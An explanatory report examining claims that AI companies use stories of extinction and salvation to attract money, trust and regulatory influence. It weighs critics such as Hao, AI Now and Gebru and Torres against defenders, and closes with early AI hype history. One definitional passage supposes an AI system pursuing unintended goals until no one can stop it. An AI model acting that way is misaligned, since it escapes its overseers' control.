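# Mythmaking in the AI industry: how stories of extinction and salvation are used to win trust and power

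## What AI companies are accused of, and how the accusation can be tested

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) warn that it could kill everyone. Many of the executives who give this warning also predict that AI will cure diseases and make the world rich. Critics accuse them of mythmaking and say that stories of extinction and salvation bring in investment, win the public's trust and let a few firms help write the rules meant to restrain them. The executives reply that the danger is real and that they would be wrong to keep quiet about it. Many researchers with no stake in the companies share the worry.

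### One sentence, signed in May 2023

The clearest case dates from May 30, 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories hold that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", together with other threats to whole societies, such as nuclear war and pandemics. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers in the field had signed it.

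Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, as did Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, then the company's chief scientist and chief technology officer. Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, the chief executive and president of Anthropic, also signed, as did Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his co-founder Shane Legg. Leaders of Meta, the owner of Facebook, did not sign, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Many signatories do not sell AI, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the climate writer Bill McKibben, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had left Google earlier that year.

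The sentence contains no probability, no date and no demand that anyone stop building. Two months earlier another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Executives of the major AI companies did not back that letter. They signed the Center's sentence, which committed them to nothing, though the Center had kept it short to "open up discussion" and to show how many experts took the danger seriously.

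The accusation came the same day, when the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) included speculation by the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz that the campaign might be connected to AI executives' calls for regulation. According to the article, Facebook had once asked for regulation and then gained a say in how lawmakers wrote it. The newspaper's columnist Brian Merchant had already argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power was good marketing for someone like Altman.

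By the autumn of 2026, both the warnings and the sums of money had grown. After Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September with a public warning, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI declared their own best models dangerous and called for regulation and independent testing. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Garance Burke asked what they had to gain and pointed to the coming midterm elections and the companies' plans to sell shares. The companies answered that Anthropic had called for regulation for several years and that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

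### The companies

OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Its founders set it up in 2015, partly out of fear of what AI might do and partly to compete with DeepMind, a laboratory Google had recently bought, as Richard Seymour recounts in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in June 2026, when it had just filed for a stock market listing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026). It has since postponed the listing to the first half of 2027.

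Dario Amodei was a vice president at OpenAI before he founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reported that the offering was the largest ever and came despite public anxiety that AI threatens lives and livelihoods. The company raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

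Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, funded by a parent company that was rich before chatbots existed. If AI companies tell danger stories to attract investors, DeepMind has less need of them than the other two. All three are frontier companies, meaning they build the most capable general-purpose models.

The usual reason given for building a technology that might kill everyone is that somebody will build it anyway, so careful people had better get there first. OpenAI made a version of this argument in its 2018 charter, writing that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any effect on how the technology changes society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. The argument can be honest, but it also turns fear into a case for funding, since the more frightening the technology is, the more it matters that the careful company has the money to stay ahead.

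### The vocabulary of the dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, but definitions vary. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) requires only that a system perform well across a wide range of tasks, much as people do. A model could meet this definition but not OpenAI's, so an executive's claim that AGI is near means little unless he says which definition he is using. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) describes new principles from Altman that focus less on future AGI than the charter did, although OpenAI still gives its mission as making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

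Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a dystopia with no way out. In public argument the phrase nearly always means extinction. Swoboda and colleagues describe two routes to extinction. People might cause it through misuse or accident, for instance by using AI to design a pathogen. Or an AI system might pursue goals its makers never intended and become too capable for anyone to stop. Only the second route usually presupposes AGI or superintelligence, so a person can warn about AI-designed pathogens without advertising an all-powerful machine.

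In this report, a danger story is a public claim that AI may cause a catastrophe, and a salvation story is a public claim that AI will end disease, poverty or other basic human limits. Either can become a myth, a shared story that people use to make sense of events and decide whom to trust. One such myth, which may be true, is that something enormous is coming and the careful builders should reach it first.

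Hype is a narrower term for claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence and attract attention or money. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and turns them into warnings. He describes it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives the example of emotion AI, software whose makers say it can read people's feelings. When critics oppose it as though it worked, they support the makers' central claim and may speed its spread into hiring and criminal investigations. Vinsel was describing an industry's critics, but Seymour applies the term to the industry's own staff.

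Finally, regulatory capture occurs when rules meant to restrain an industry come to serve the firms they cover. For example, expensive safety rules might be a nuisance to Anthropic but put a start-up out of business. Matt Stoller makes a related charge in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026). He argues that the more immediate danger is that the people building AI will decide how the law governs them.

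### Why usefulness, belief and truth come apart

A roofer tells a homeowner that her roof will leak by winter, and he stands to earn several thousand dollars if she believes him. She calls a surveyor, who finds rotten rafters, so the roofer's claim was true as well as useful to him. Her neighbor, who has nothing to sell, sincerely warns her that the chimney is about to fall, but the surveyor finds it sound. The roofer's interest was a good reason to call the surveyor, but it wasn't evidence about the condition of the rafters.

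Outsiders who want to test an AI company's claims often have to rely on the company for access. As Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out, the companies work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, so they may be warning about things that outsiders cannot yet check.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) distinguishes more clearly than most work between whether talk of extinction benefits technology companies and whether it is true. It lists the benefits: the companies' products look powerful, regulators listen to their executives, recruits find the work important, investors see a reason to join the race, and awkward questions about copyright and surveillance get less attention. It notes that some critics ask safety researchers to admit these benefits whether or not the danger is real. The mechanisms are plausible, but the paper does not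 measure how strong any of them is.

### Five questions

The evidence for what the companies said is their own wording in essays, testimony, interviews and filings, along with the date and audience of each statement. Paraphrases tend to exaggerate. In a resignation post, Coxon wrote of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade. The sentence Altman signed in 2023 contains no deadline, so a critic who cites it as proof that Altman made the same claim is exaggerating what he signed.

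Whether a company's claims went beyond the evidence depends on how much evidence a claim needs. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) sets a high standard. It treats a claim about what AI does or can do as hype unless the claim is supported by reproducible research that holds outside the original experiment, or by a derivation from mathematical or statistical theory. This standard suits claims about existing products. If a company says that its model can break into computers, for example, outsiders with access can test it. But no experiment on today's models can establish that a later one will kill people, cure cancer or stay harmless, so the predictions of pessimists, optimists and skeptics would all count as hype.

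*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses the term "deep hype" for promises of a transformed civilization that are too distant and vaguely dated to check now. Such forecasts need other tests, such as whether experts with nothing to gain make the same forecast and whether the smaller predictions along the way come true.

*Did the speakers believe what they said?* Public statements are almost no help here, because a sincere executive and a cynical one would make the same ones. Private messages, records from before the speaker had a company to promote, and choices that went against the speaker's own interests are better evidence. The answer will also differ from person to person within a firm. A chief scientist may be deeply worried about a danger that the sales department sees as useful publicity.

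*Did audiences respond with trust, money or deference?* Share prices, funding rounds, sales figures and opinion polls bear on this, and the difficulty is cause. Investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion while extinction was in the headlines. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that the one caused the other. They propose a simpler explanation: ChatGPT drew in the money, and the rush of money then raised the alarm. Theirs is a philosophers' argument about which explanation is simpler, and a study of investors could still overturn it. There is a small piece of evidence on their side from 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion in September to $1.25 trillion because investors showed less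 interest than it expected. Those were the months when its warnings were loudest. (They were also months of general nervousness about an AI bubble, so not much hangs on it.)

To test whether these stories brought the companies political power, researchers can examine lobbying disclosures, drafts of bills, campaign spending and the final text of laws. Meetings with ministers show only access, so evidence of power would be rules that end up closer to what the companies wanted than they would otherwise have been. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk pushes aside dangers that exist today, such as the military use of AI. If she is right, the companies also benefit when legislators don't hold hearings on those dangers, a gain that leaves hardly any trace in such records.

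### Three readings

One version of the accusation is that the warnings are deliberate marketing, and that the speakers knowingly exaggerate a danger because doing so benefits them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, comes close to this view when he dismisses calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Fewer critics hold the view in full than headlines suggest. Seymour's essay has "sales pitch" in its title, but he writes that he does not doubt the good faith of insiders such as Coxon. He thinks they are mistaken, because he believes a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does.

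Another reading is that the warnings are genuine. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) rejects as "clearly false" the accusations that the companies are hyping their product, distracting people from present harms, or angling for rules that shut out competitors. He argues that experts outside the companies worry just as much, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the warnings would be very stupid as corporate plots. The first argument bears on whether the danger is real, the second on whether the leaders are sincere, and the third on whether such a plot could work. None of them rules out that a warning is sincere and also helps sell the product.

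The remaining reading is that the warnings help sell the technology, "intentional or not", as Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in an essay published six days before Alexander's. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) quotes Coxon's insistence that his warning is not a marketing stunt and replies that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". He reasons that a technology that could wipe out civilization can surely handle some office email.

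| | Do the warnings help the companies? | Do the speakers mean them? | Is the danger real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, quoted by ABC News | He says they help China | No, a "HOAX" | No |
| Richard Seymour in Jacobin | Yes | Yes, for insiders such as Coxon | No, a "fantasy" |
| Serazio | Yes | It makes no difference to the sale | It can be |
| Alexander | No | Yes | Independent experts take it seriously |

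Private records could show that an executive publicly warns of a danger he privately dismisses. They would not resolve the disagreement between Alexander and Serazio, because Serazio's argument does not depend on anyone being insincere. The two disagree about buyers and investors, and on that question Serazio offers more reasoning than data. He did study more than seventy television commercials for AI, and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The commercials he describes promise help with book clubs, fan letters and eulogies. If talk of extinction helps sell AI, the buyers it persuades are presumably not the people these commercials are aimed at.

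## Theories of how these stories produce power

Serazio links extinction to office email in a single step. Other critics give longer accounts of how talk of extinction and salvation wins money, loyal staff and political favor. They disagree about who is deceiving whom, and a few of their theories would be hard to disprove whatever happened.

### A civilizing mission

In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao draws on interviews with more than 260 people who worked for OpenAI or were close to it, and compares the company to a colonial empire. In her account, the founders first wanted to take the lead in AI from Google, and then came up with a good story about why it was morally right for them to have it. With that story they could convince employees that the ends justify the means, attract investors and quiet alarmed outsiders. The company could then, she argues, take labor, energy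 and other people's writing on a scale it would otherwise have had to defend, under what she called "the banner of a civilizing mission" in an interview with Big Think.

Hao's historical example is Christianity. TechCrunch's *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI, AGI evangelists* compares European powers, which promised to save souls while they extracted resources, to OpenAI, which promises AGI for the benefit of all humanity. Her example from OpenAI is its nonprofit status. The founders presented it as part of the mission, and by her account they quickly dropped it once it hindered them.

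In the last step of Hao's theory, people in the AI industry come to believe their own myth. In a Mashable interview, reposted by Creative Collaboration as *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (2025), she compared the industry to Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. As she tells it, Lady Jessica builds a myth around her son Paul so that he will become powerful, and Paul gradually comes to believe it. Hao thinks people in AI talk mostly to one another until they lose sight of where the story came from. She had expected to find only rhetoric, but her interviews changed her mind.

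(In the novel the legend is older than Jessica. Her order planted it on the planet long before, and she exploits it when she and her son need protection. That version may fit AI better, since novelists and futurists were describing superhuman machines decades before OpenAI's founders had anything to sell.)

Hao's argument would be weaker if one of these companies gave up a commanding lead, or a great deal of money, because its mission required it. A small sacrifice wouldn't weaken the argument, because empires have always been able to make those without serious loss.

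Hao's theory is weaker at explaining people who want nobody to build the technology. In a Democracy Now! interview transcribed by The Singju Post, she says that utopians and doomers both conclude that "they need to be the ones to control the technology". That describes the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic well, but not Eliezer Yudkowsky, the main co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, who wants the companies shut down. Hao told Big Think that his talk of existential risk also feeds the companies' power. But if a campaign to close the companies counts as support for them, it is hard to see what someone who believed in the danger could say without supporting them. Hao's partial answer is that some safety advocates admit to her that they tried to slow the technology down and ended up speeding it up. This is a claim about consequences, which evidence about who funded and joined the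 companies could support or refute.

### The argument that ends other arguments

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". The argument is that AGI could solve almost any problem and is near enough to be worth waiting for. Anyone who accepts both claims has a reason to put AGI ahead of every other goal and every other way of solving problems, because it will be worth whatever it costs to build. Officials can then delay regulating the AI already in use. Nurses and teachers, who know what happens in a ward or a classroom, lose their standing as experts to people who know about AI.

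The institute's best example is Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. He dismissed the climate damage from data centers by arguing that people aren't set up to coordinate a solution to climate change anyway, so it makes more sense to build the data centers and let AGI solve it. The institute observes that earlier promoters of technical fixes at least had to show how the fix would work, while promoters of AGI don't. By the same logic, a government that expected AI to make scientific discoveries at the pace Dario Amodei promises might decide it no longer needed to fund science.

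The lack of an agreed definition of AGI helps these stories produce power. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of AGI mostly serve the financial interests of whoever is trying to build it. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said that he has no one-sentence definition. IE University's *How AI Companies Became Empires* reports that Hao compares AGI to the enchanted mirror in Harry Potter, which shows each person what they most desire.

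AI Now thinks that stories about AI's dangers, like promises about its benefits, often make flawed systems look all-powerful and encourage the idea of an arms race in which the United States must keep the technology from China. It gives the tightening of American export controls as an example, though these controls can hurt the industry as well as help it, since they also reduce American chip makers' sales.

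The promise of AI's benefits may end other arguments less often than AI Now's theory suggests. Hao told Big Think that dozens of communities were protesting against data centers and had in effect blocked or reshaped some of them. Residents had presumably heard that AI would cure cancer, and they kept arguing. AI Now could reply that its theory is about national governments, which have been generous to the industry, but then it would need to explain why the same promise persuades senators and not county boards.

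The institute also relies on a survey that it doesn't need. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published the views of nearly five hundred AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is old for this field, and its question leaves open whether some other approach would succeed. Schmidt's argument would be poor even if AGI were a year away, because the obstacle he names is that people can't agree to act, and he hasn't shown how a more intelligent machine would make them agree.

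Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, is more concerned with the effect on regulation. When people describe AI as a coming god or the end of the species, audits, product liability and licensing seem inadequate. Legislators may conclude that nothing they can do would matter, or they may defer to the few people who claim to understand the technology. Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* that a single verb can have a similar effect, because when people say that an AI system "decided" something, they lose sight of the company or public authority that chose to use it and could answer for the result.

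Nuclear weapons are an obvious counterexample to Vallor's theory. People have talked about them in apocalyptic terms since 1945, and governments responded with inspectors, inventories and seals on doors. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI gave their gravest warnings in the autumn of 2026, they also called for independent testing, an ordinary form of regulation. Vallor's theory has the psychology backwards if the lawmakers who fear extinction most turn out to be the ones writing routine rules about testing and incident reports.

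Rehak's paper also shows how critics can weaken their case by resting it on what AI can't do. He writes that all existing AI, including large language models, is "undoubtedly" narrow, meaning useful only in the task area it was built for. But people now use a single large language model to write software, translate contracts and interpret photographs. His point about responsibility still holds, because a company is as responsible for a versatile product as for a narrow one.

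### Promises that organize money

Sociologists who study expectations note that investors, graduate students and ministries must make decisions about a technology that doesn't exist yet, without being able to check its promise. So they watch one another. An investor's money makes a student's choice of field look sensible, the arrival of talented students makes the investor look shrewd, and a ministry notices both and draws up a national plan. This can happen without anyone lying or even being especially convinced. Harro van Lente, whose work in the 1990s helped found this line of research, described how a promise that enough people share becomes a requirement, so engineers have to deliver it and a firm that stays out has to explain why.

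Belsunces Gonçalves applies this to AGI and tries to explain why the promise has lasted longer than most. People can tell whether a narrowly defined product such as insulin works, and if it doesn't, its promoters struggle to win back support. AGI has no agreed definition, use, date or business model, so its promoters can revise one of these after a disappointment and keep promoting it. Venture capitalists are comfortable with that because they make their money by backing companies that have no profits yet but might grow enormously. The paper's main example is the funding round of up to $40 billion that OpenAI announced in April 2025 to pursue AGI, which was then the largest by any private technology start-up.

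Stories of danger can also serve investors, who can back AI safety or biosecurity and present themselves as guardians of humanity's survival. This makes a risky investment look like a duty. Belsunces Gonçalves gives the example of Worldcoin, another of Altman's ventures, which offers proof of identity and a financial network for a world full of AI. Worldcoin sells a remedy for a problem that Altman's company OpenAI helps to create.

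The paper describes promises of this kind as nearly impossible to verify in the present, but its own list of forecasts makes that seem too strong. In 2011 Shane Legg of DeepMind gave even odds of AGI by 2028. Altman wrote in September 2024 of superintelligence in "a few thousand days", which runs out in the early 2030s. Amodei said a month later that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or take much longer. Demis Hassabis said in 2025 that it would begin to happen in 2030. Amodei's caveat protects him if 2026 proves too early, and all four men could dispute definitions, but the dates are close enough that a missed forecast could embarrass the person who made it. The forecasts also don't show the date being pushed back to keep investors interested, since Legg's is the oldest of the four and its date falls among the others.

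Belsunces Gonçalves is also inconsistent about whether AGI is feasible. Early in the paper, the question is strongly controversial, with some researchers arguing that current methods can never produce AGI and others that language models already amount to it. The discussion section calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", though nothing earlier in the paper settles the controversy.

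The older sociology, by contrast, is compatible with either outcome, so it can't be used to predict whether AGI will arrive. If AGI arrives, the shared promise helped to build it, and if AGI never arrives, the promise was hype. The theory could still be wrong about whether money follows promises or results. If funding rose and fell with revenue and measured performance, and hardly moved when executives changed their predictions, shared expectations would explain little.

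### Critics who repeat the pitch

Lee Vinsel's idea of criti-hype is that critics also help spread a company's inflated claims. When journalists report the critics' warnings, the claims reach people who would never have believed the company's own marketing. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* links the idea to an example from the writer Cory Doctorow, who says that Zuckerberg keeps selling investors a "mind-control ray", meaning the exaggerated claim that Meta's technology is extremely good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta controls our minds is repeating what Meta's sales staff tell advertisers.

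Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* extended the term to extinction, where it fits less well. In Doctorow's example, critics borrowed a claim the company had made, whereas companies mostly took up warnings of extinction that critics had already made. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, were writing about machines that escape human control before OpenAI existed, and the company's founders adopted their worry.

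A warning is criti-hype only if the claim behind it is inflated. If Meta really could control minds, the people who warned about it would have been doing a public service, and the advertisers would have learned something true. Anyone who calls extinction warnings criti-hype is therefore assuming that AI won't become capable enough to cause extinction, and needs to support that assumption with evidence.

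The phrase "wishful worries" comes from the historian David Brock, who used it in 2019 for problems that it would be nice to have, compared with the ones people actually suffer from. Worrying about how to live with a machine that can do everything, for example, assumes that someone can build one. Belsunces Gonçalves applies the phrase to existential risk and argues that executives who voice such worries come to look like ethical guardians of the future. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel similarly criticizes fellow academics who denounce the harm technology does today and then study gadgets that hardly anyone uses yet.

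Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium gives human clones and designer babies as examples of wishful worries. It accepts that people need to imagine harms as well as benefits, and objects only to writing laws without evidence of actual harm. The second example is weaker now, because in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. A court later sent him to prison. He was trying to make the girls resistant to HIV, not to choose their height or eye color, but the years ethicists had spent on the subject were still worthwhile.

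Waiting for evidence of harm before legislating is sensible for most inventions, because a society can survive the first accident and learn from it. For extinction, it means never legislating. But someone who drops the rule altogether could justify almost any law by imagining a bad enough outcome. Brock's phrase doesn't help to find a middle ground. It would help to be able to tell a worry that is early from one that will never come true, which requires looking at the technology.

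### Faith and conspiracy

Hao told Scientific American (*OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*) that the quest for AGI is "a faith-based idea", a quasi-religious notion that a kind of AI god will emerge and solve all of humanity's problems. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) describes tech "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Several scholars have taken the religious comparison much further.

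The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western engineering has had a religious purpose since the Middle Ages, when some monks began to see the practical arts as a way to recover the perfection that Adam had lost. Engineers inherited this hope but mostly forgot its source. Noble counted AI among the hope's modern forms because AI's pioneers wanted to free the mind from the mortal body. He thought that people working toward transcendence grow impatient with ordinary needs and neglect them when deciding how to spend the money they control.

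In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He found that they share a plot in which the present world is corrupt and limited, a new one is about to replace it, and the faithful will enter it in purified bodies. For Moravec, this means minds running on machines. Geraci argued that such books bring prestige to robotics and AI and help researchers win funding, but he didn't think this made their authors frauds.

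In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres gave the name TESCREAL to a family of beliefs: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are movements that look forward to enhanced humans, runaway machine intelligence and a future in space. Rationalism here means an online community devoted to better reasoning, effective altruism is a movement to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism is the view that protecting the far future should be a central moral concern. Gebru and Torres trace these beliefs back to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the beliefs have given the AGI companies founders, donors and a moral argument that makes the harm AI does today look small next to the trillions of future people who could live in a machine-made paradise.

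That argument does influence some people in the field. But the bundle includes people who want opposite things. Belsunces Gonçalves contrasts Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI and opposes regulating it, with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who are more alarmed and prefer centralized control. In 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* for the world to shut AI development down. If the same bundle of beliefs leads one man to build AGI and another to demand that governments forbid it, we can't tell what someone will do with power from knowing that he holds those beliefs.

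A belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. Georges Lemaître was a Catholic priest when he proposed that the universe had expanded from a single primeval atom. Some physicists distrusted the idea because it sounded so much like Genesis, but astronomers settled the matter with telescopes. Religious readings of AI are most useful for explaining why employees accept long hours, secrecy and harm to others, and they would explain this equally well whether or not a godlike AI is coming.

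They do make one prediction that outsiders can check, which is that believers won't respond to evidence. Hao says OpenAI's developers doubled down after GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, which fits the prediction. But she also says that both camps in the company shifted a little some years earlier, when outsiders copied GPT-2, a model OpenAI had held back as dangerous, and nothing terrible happened.

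In October 2025, Will Douglas Heaven, an editor at MIT Technology Review, likened belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. In his account, believers think they can see a great change that most people are missing, and their idea is vague enough to survive any number of missed dates. They treat each missed date as a reason to announce a new one, and investors who fear being left out keep funding them in the meantime. The comparison would not fit a forecaster who named a date and a clear test, turned out to be wrong, and then gave up the belief.

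The comparison with conspiracy theories is weakest on secrecy. A conspiracy theory usually alleges a secret plot, but the people building AGI announce their plans at press conferences and ask for money to carry them out. The cynical version of the mythmaking accusation is closer to a conspiracy theory, because it does allege a secret. Alexander already turns the charge back on the accusers with the phrase "Corporate Plot" in his title.

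### What AI does to workers without anyone's faith

All these critics assume that it matters whether people believe the story. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer say they think this assumption leads critics to criticize the wrong thing. They agree that there is plenty of hype and admire many of the people who attack it, but they object that calling something hype is a technical complaint that the product doesn't work as advertised. If all the hype vanished overnight, they write, hardly any problem would go away.

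Blix and Glimmer's main example is wages. They agree with Bender and Hanna that talk of AI replacing workers is a form of advertising, but they say it is aimed at investors and corporate customers. Workers hear a threat, much like the one in a mandatory meeting about the dangers of joining a union. Blix and Glimmer argue that an employer can hold wages down with a machine that is cheap and passable, even if it is worse than the employee. They point to IKEA furniture and fast fashion, which took over their markets from the low end even though everyone knew the products fell apart. They imagine a licensed therapist who supervises ten chat windows at once, and junior programmers with a few weeks' training who earn the pay of unskilled labor.

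Blix and Glimmer give a harsher example from the US State Department, which has used AI to scan social media posts and cancel visas. Such software will flag the wrong people, but Blix and Glimmer argue that these errors are no obstacle if the aim is to frighten foreign students into silence, because a student who can't predict whom the system will flag has even more reason to keep quiet.

Blix and Glimmer argue persuasively that a product can do damage without living up to its advertising, but less persuasively that debunking the advertising is beside the point. A threat of replacement works better on workers who believe it, so a union could bargain from a stronger position if it showed its members how poorly the software performs. Blix and Glimmer answer that employers will accept worse work at a lower price, as shoppers do with fast fashion. That is a prediction about particular occupations,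 and it would fail wherever employers bought the cheap substitute, lost customers, and went back to hiring at the old wage.

Their argument also implies, though they don't dwell on it, that if AI becomes capable enough to replace workers outright, the pressure on wages will get worse, and critics who called the technology a bubble will have left the public unprepared.

### Cynics, converts and lifelong believers

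These theories give incompatible accounts of what the storytellers believe. The cynic knows the story is false or exaggerated and tells it for gain. Hao's convert first tells the story because it is useful, then comes to believe it. Noble, Geraci, and Gebru and Torres describe people who believed the story from the start and benefited from it later. IE University's account of Hao's findings adds employees who know they are working inside a myth and embrace it. That is hard to reconcile with her *Dune* comparison, in which people believe the myth because they don't know someone created it, though both kinds of people could work at the same company. Hao told Scientific American that it is really hard to work out whether Altman believes or has simply found other people's beliefs politically useful.

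Comparing what company leaders said in public and in private, and how it changed over time, would help show whether they are cynics, converts or lifelong believers. A cynic should be calmer in his private messages than in his speeches. A convert should have started calm and become fervent as his company grew. A lifelong believer should have said the same alarming things when he had nothing to sell, and according to Alexander the leaders of these companies did. If he is right, the *Dune* comparison fails for them. It could still hold for the employees Hao interviewed over several years, because she noticed their language becoming more religious the longer they stayed.

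AI Now and the sociologists of expectations don't need to know whether speakers are sincere, because on their theories a sincere promise attracts money as well as an insincere one. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) explains how a sincere speaker can still mislead people. Many words in AI have both a narrow technical meaning and a rich everyday one. An engineer who says that a model is "aligned" may mean that it scored well on a particular measure of people's preferences, but a senator hears that it shares human values. If someone objects, the engineer can say that only the narrow meaning was intended. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting". Their clearest case is a well-known paper on getting language models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which says in its title that the method "Elicits Reasoning" but leaves open in the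 text whether the model is really reasoning.

LaCroix and colleagues count such wording as strategic because its effects are foreseeable and institutions reward it, whatever the speaker intends. This definition avoids the need to prove intent, but it could also cover harmless borrowing of everyday words. Physicists gave "work" and "force" narrow technical meanings, and nobody accuses them of manipulation. AI differs, if at all, in that the audience misunderstands the words and the speaker benefits. Researchers could test this by asking senators and investors what they think an "aligned" model is. If most of them gave the engineer's definition, the companies would be gaining nothing from the double meaning.

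## Historical comparison: promises and fears before the present companies

People were promising thinking machines, and warning about them, decades before OpenAI existed. Their record helps show whether promises about AI attracted funding before anyone could check them, and whether today's companies made up the danger.

### Promises from 1957 to 1992

In July 1958 the US Navy and the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron to reporters in Washington. It was an early neural network, a machine that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections. The New York Times wrote that the Navy expected it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The reporters had seen an IBM computer simulate a perceptron and tell whether a square was on the left or the right, which it did correctly 97 times out of 100.

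Rosenblatt later complained about the press, but he had made large promises himself. In his laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) announced the coming birth of a machine that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". Later in the article, he admitted that without training, the version he had developed so far ended up giving the same answer to everything it was shown.

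The Navy had been paying for the work since July 1957, so the publicity can't have won the original grant. It may have protected the later ones. Marshall Yovits, who managed the Navy's funding, said in an interview that a government agency needs press releases to keep public support. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who wanted to stop money flowing to neural networks, published a book proving that simple versions had severe limits. Funding then fell to almost nothing, according to a textbook quoted by Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*

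Herbert Simon, who pioneered a rival approach based on logic and symbols, made his best-known forecasts in a 1957 speech written with Allen Newell. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997 (Conversable Economist blog, 2020), thirty years after Simon's deadline.

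Some famous quotations from the period are less reliable than they look. Simon is often mocked for writing in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Muehlhauser read the original and found that Simon expected people to keep many jobs, including face-to-face service work. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the same article got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42 percent thought human-level machines were more than fifty years away.

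It is hard to say how much money the bold forecasts brought in. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that early AI researchers had nothing to sell, so they depended on persuading rich sponsors that spectacular success was near. But the American military funded most computing research at the time, and AI's share was small. The Pentagon's research agency gave money to a few well-connected laboratories without competitive review or any commitment to specific results, so knowing the right official may have helped researchers there more than making bold forecasts.

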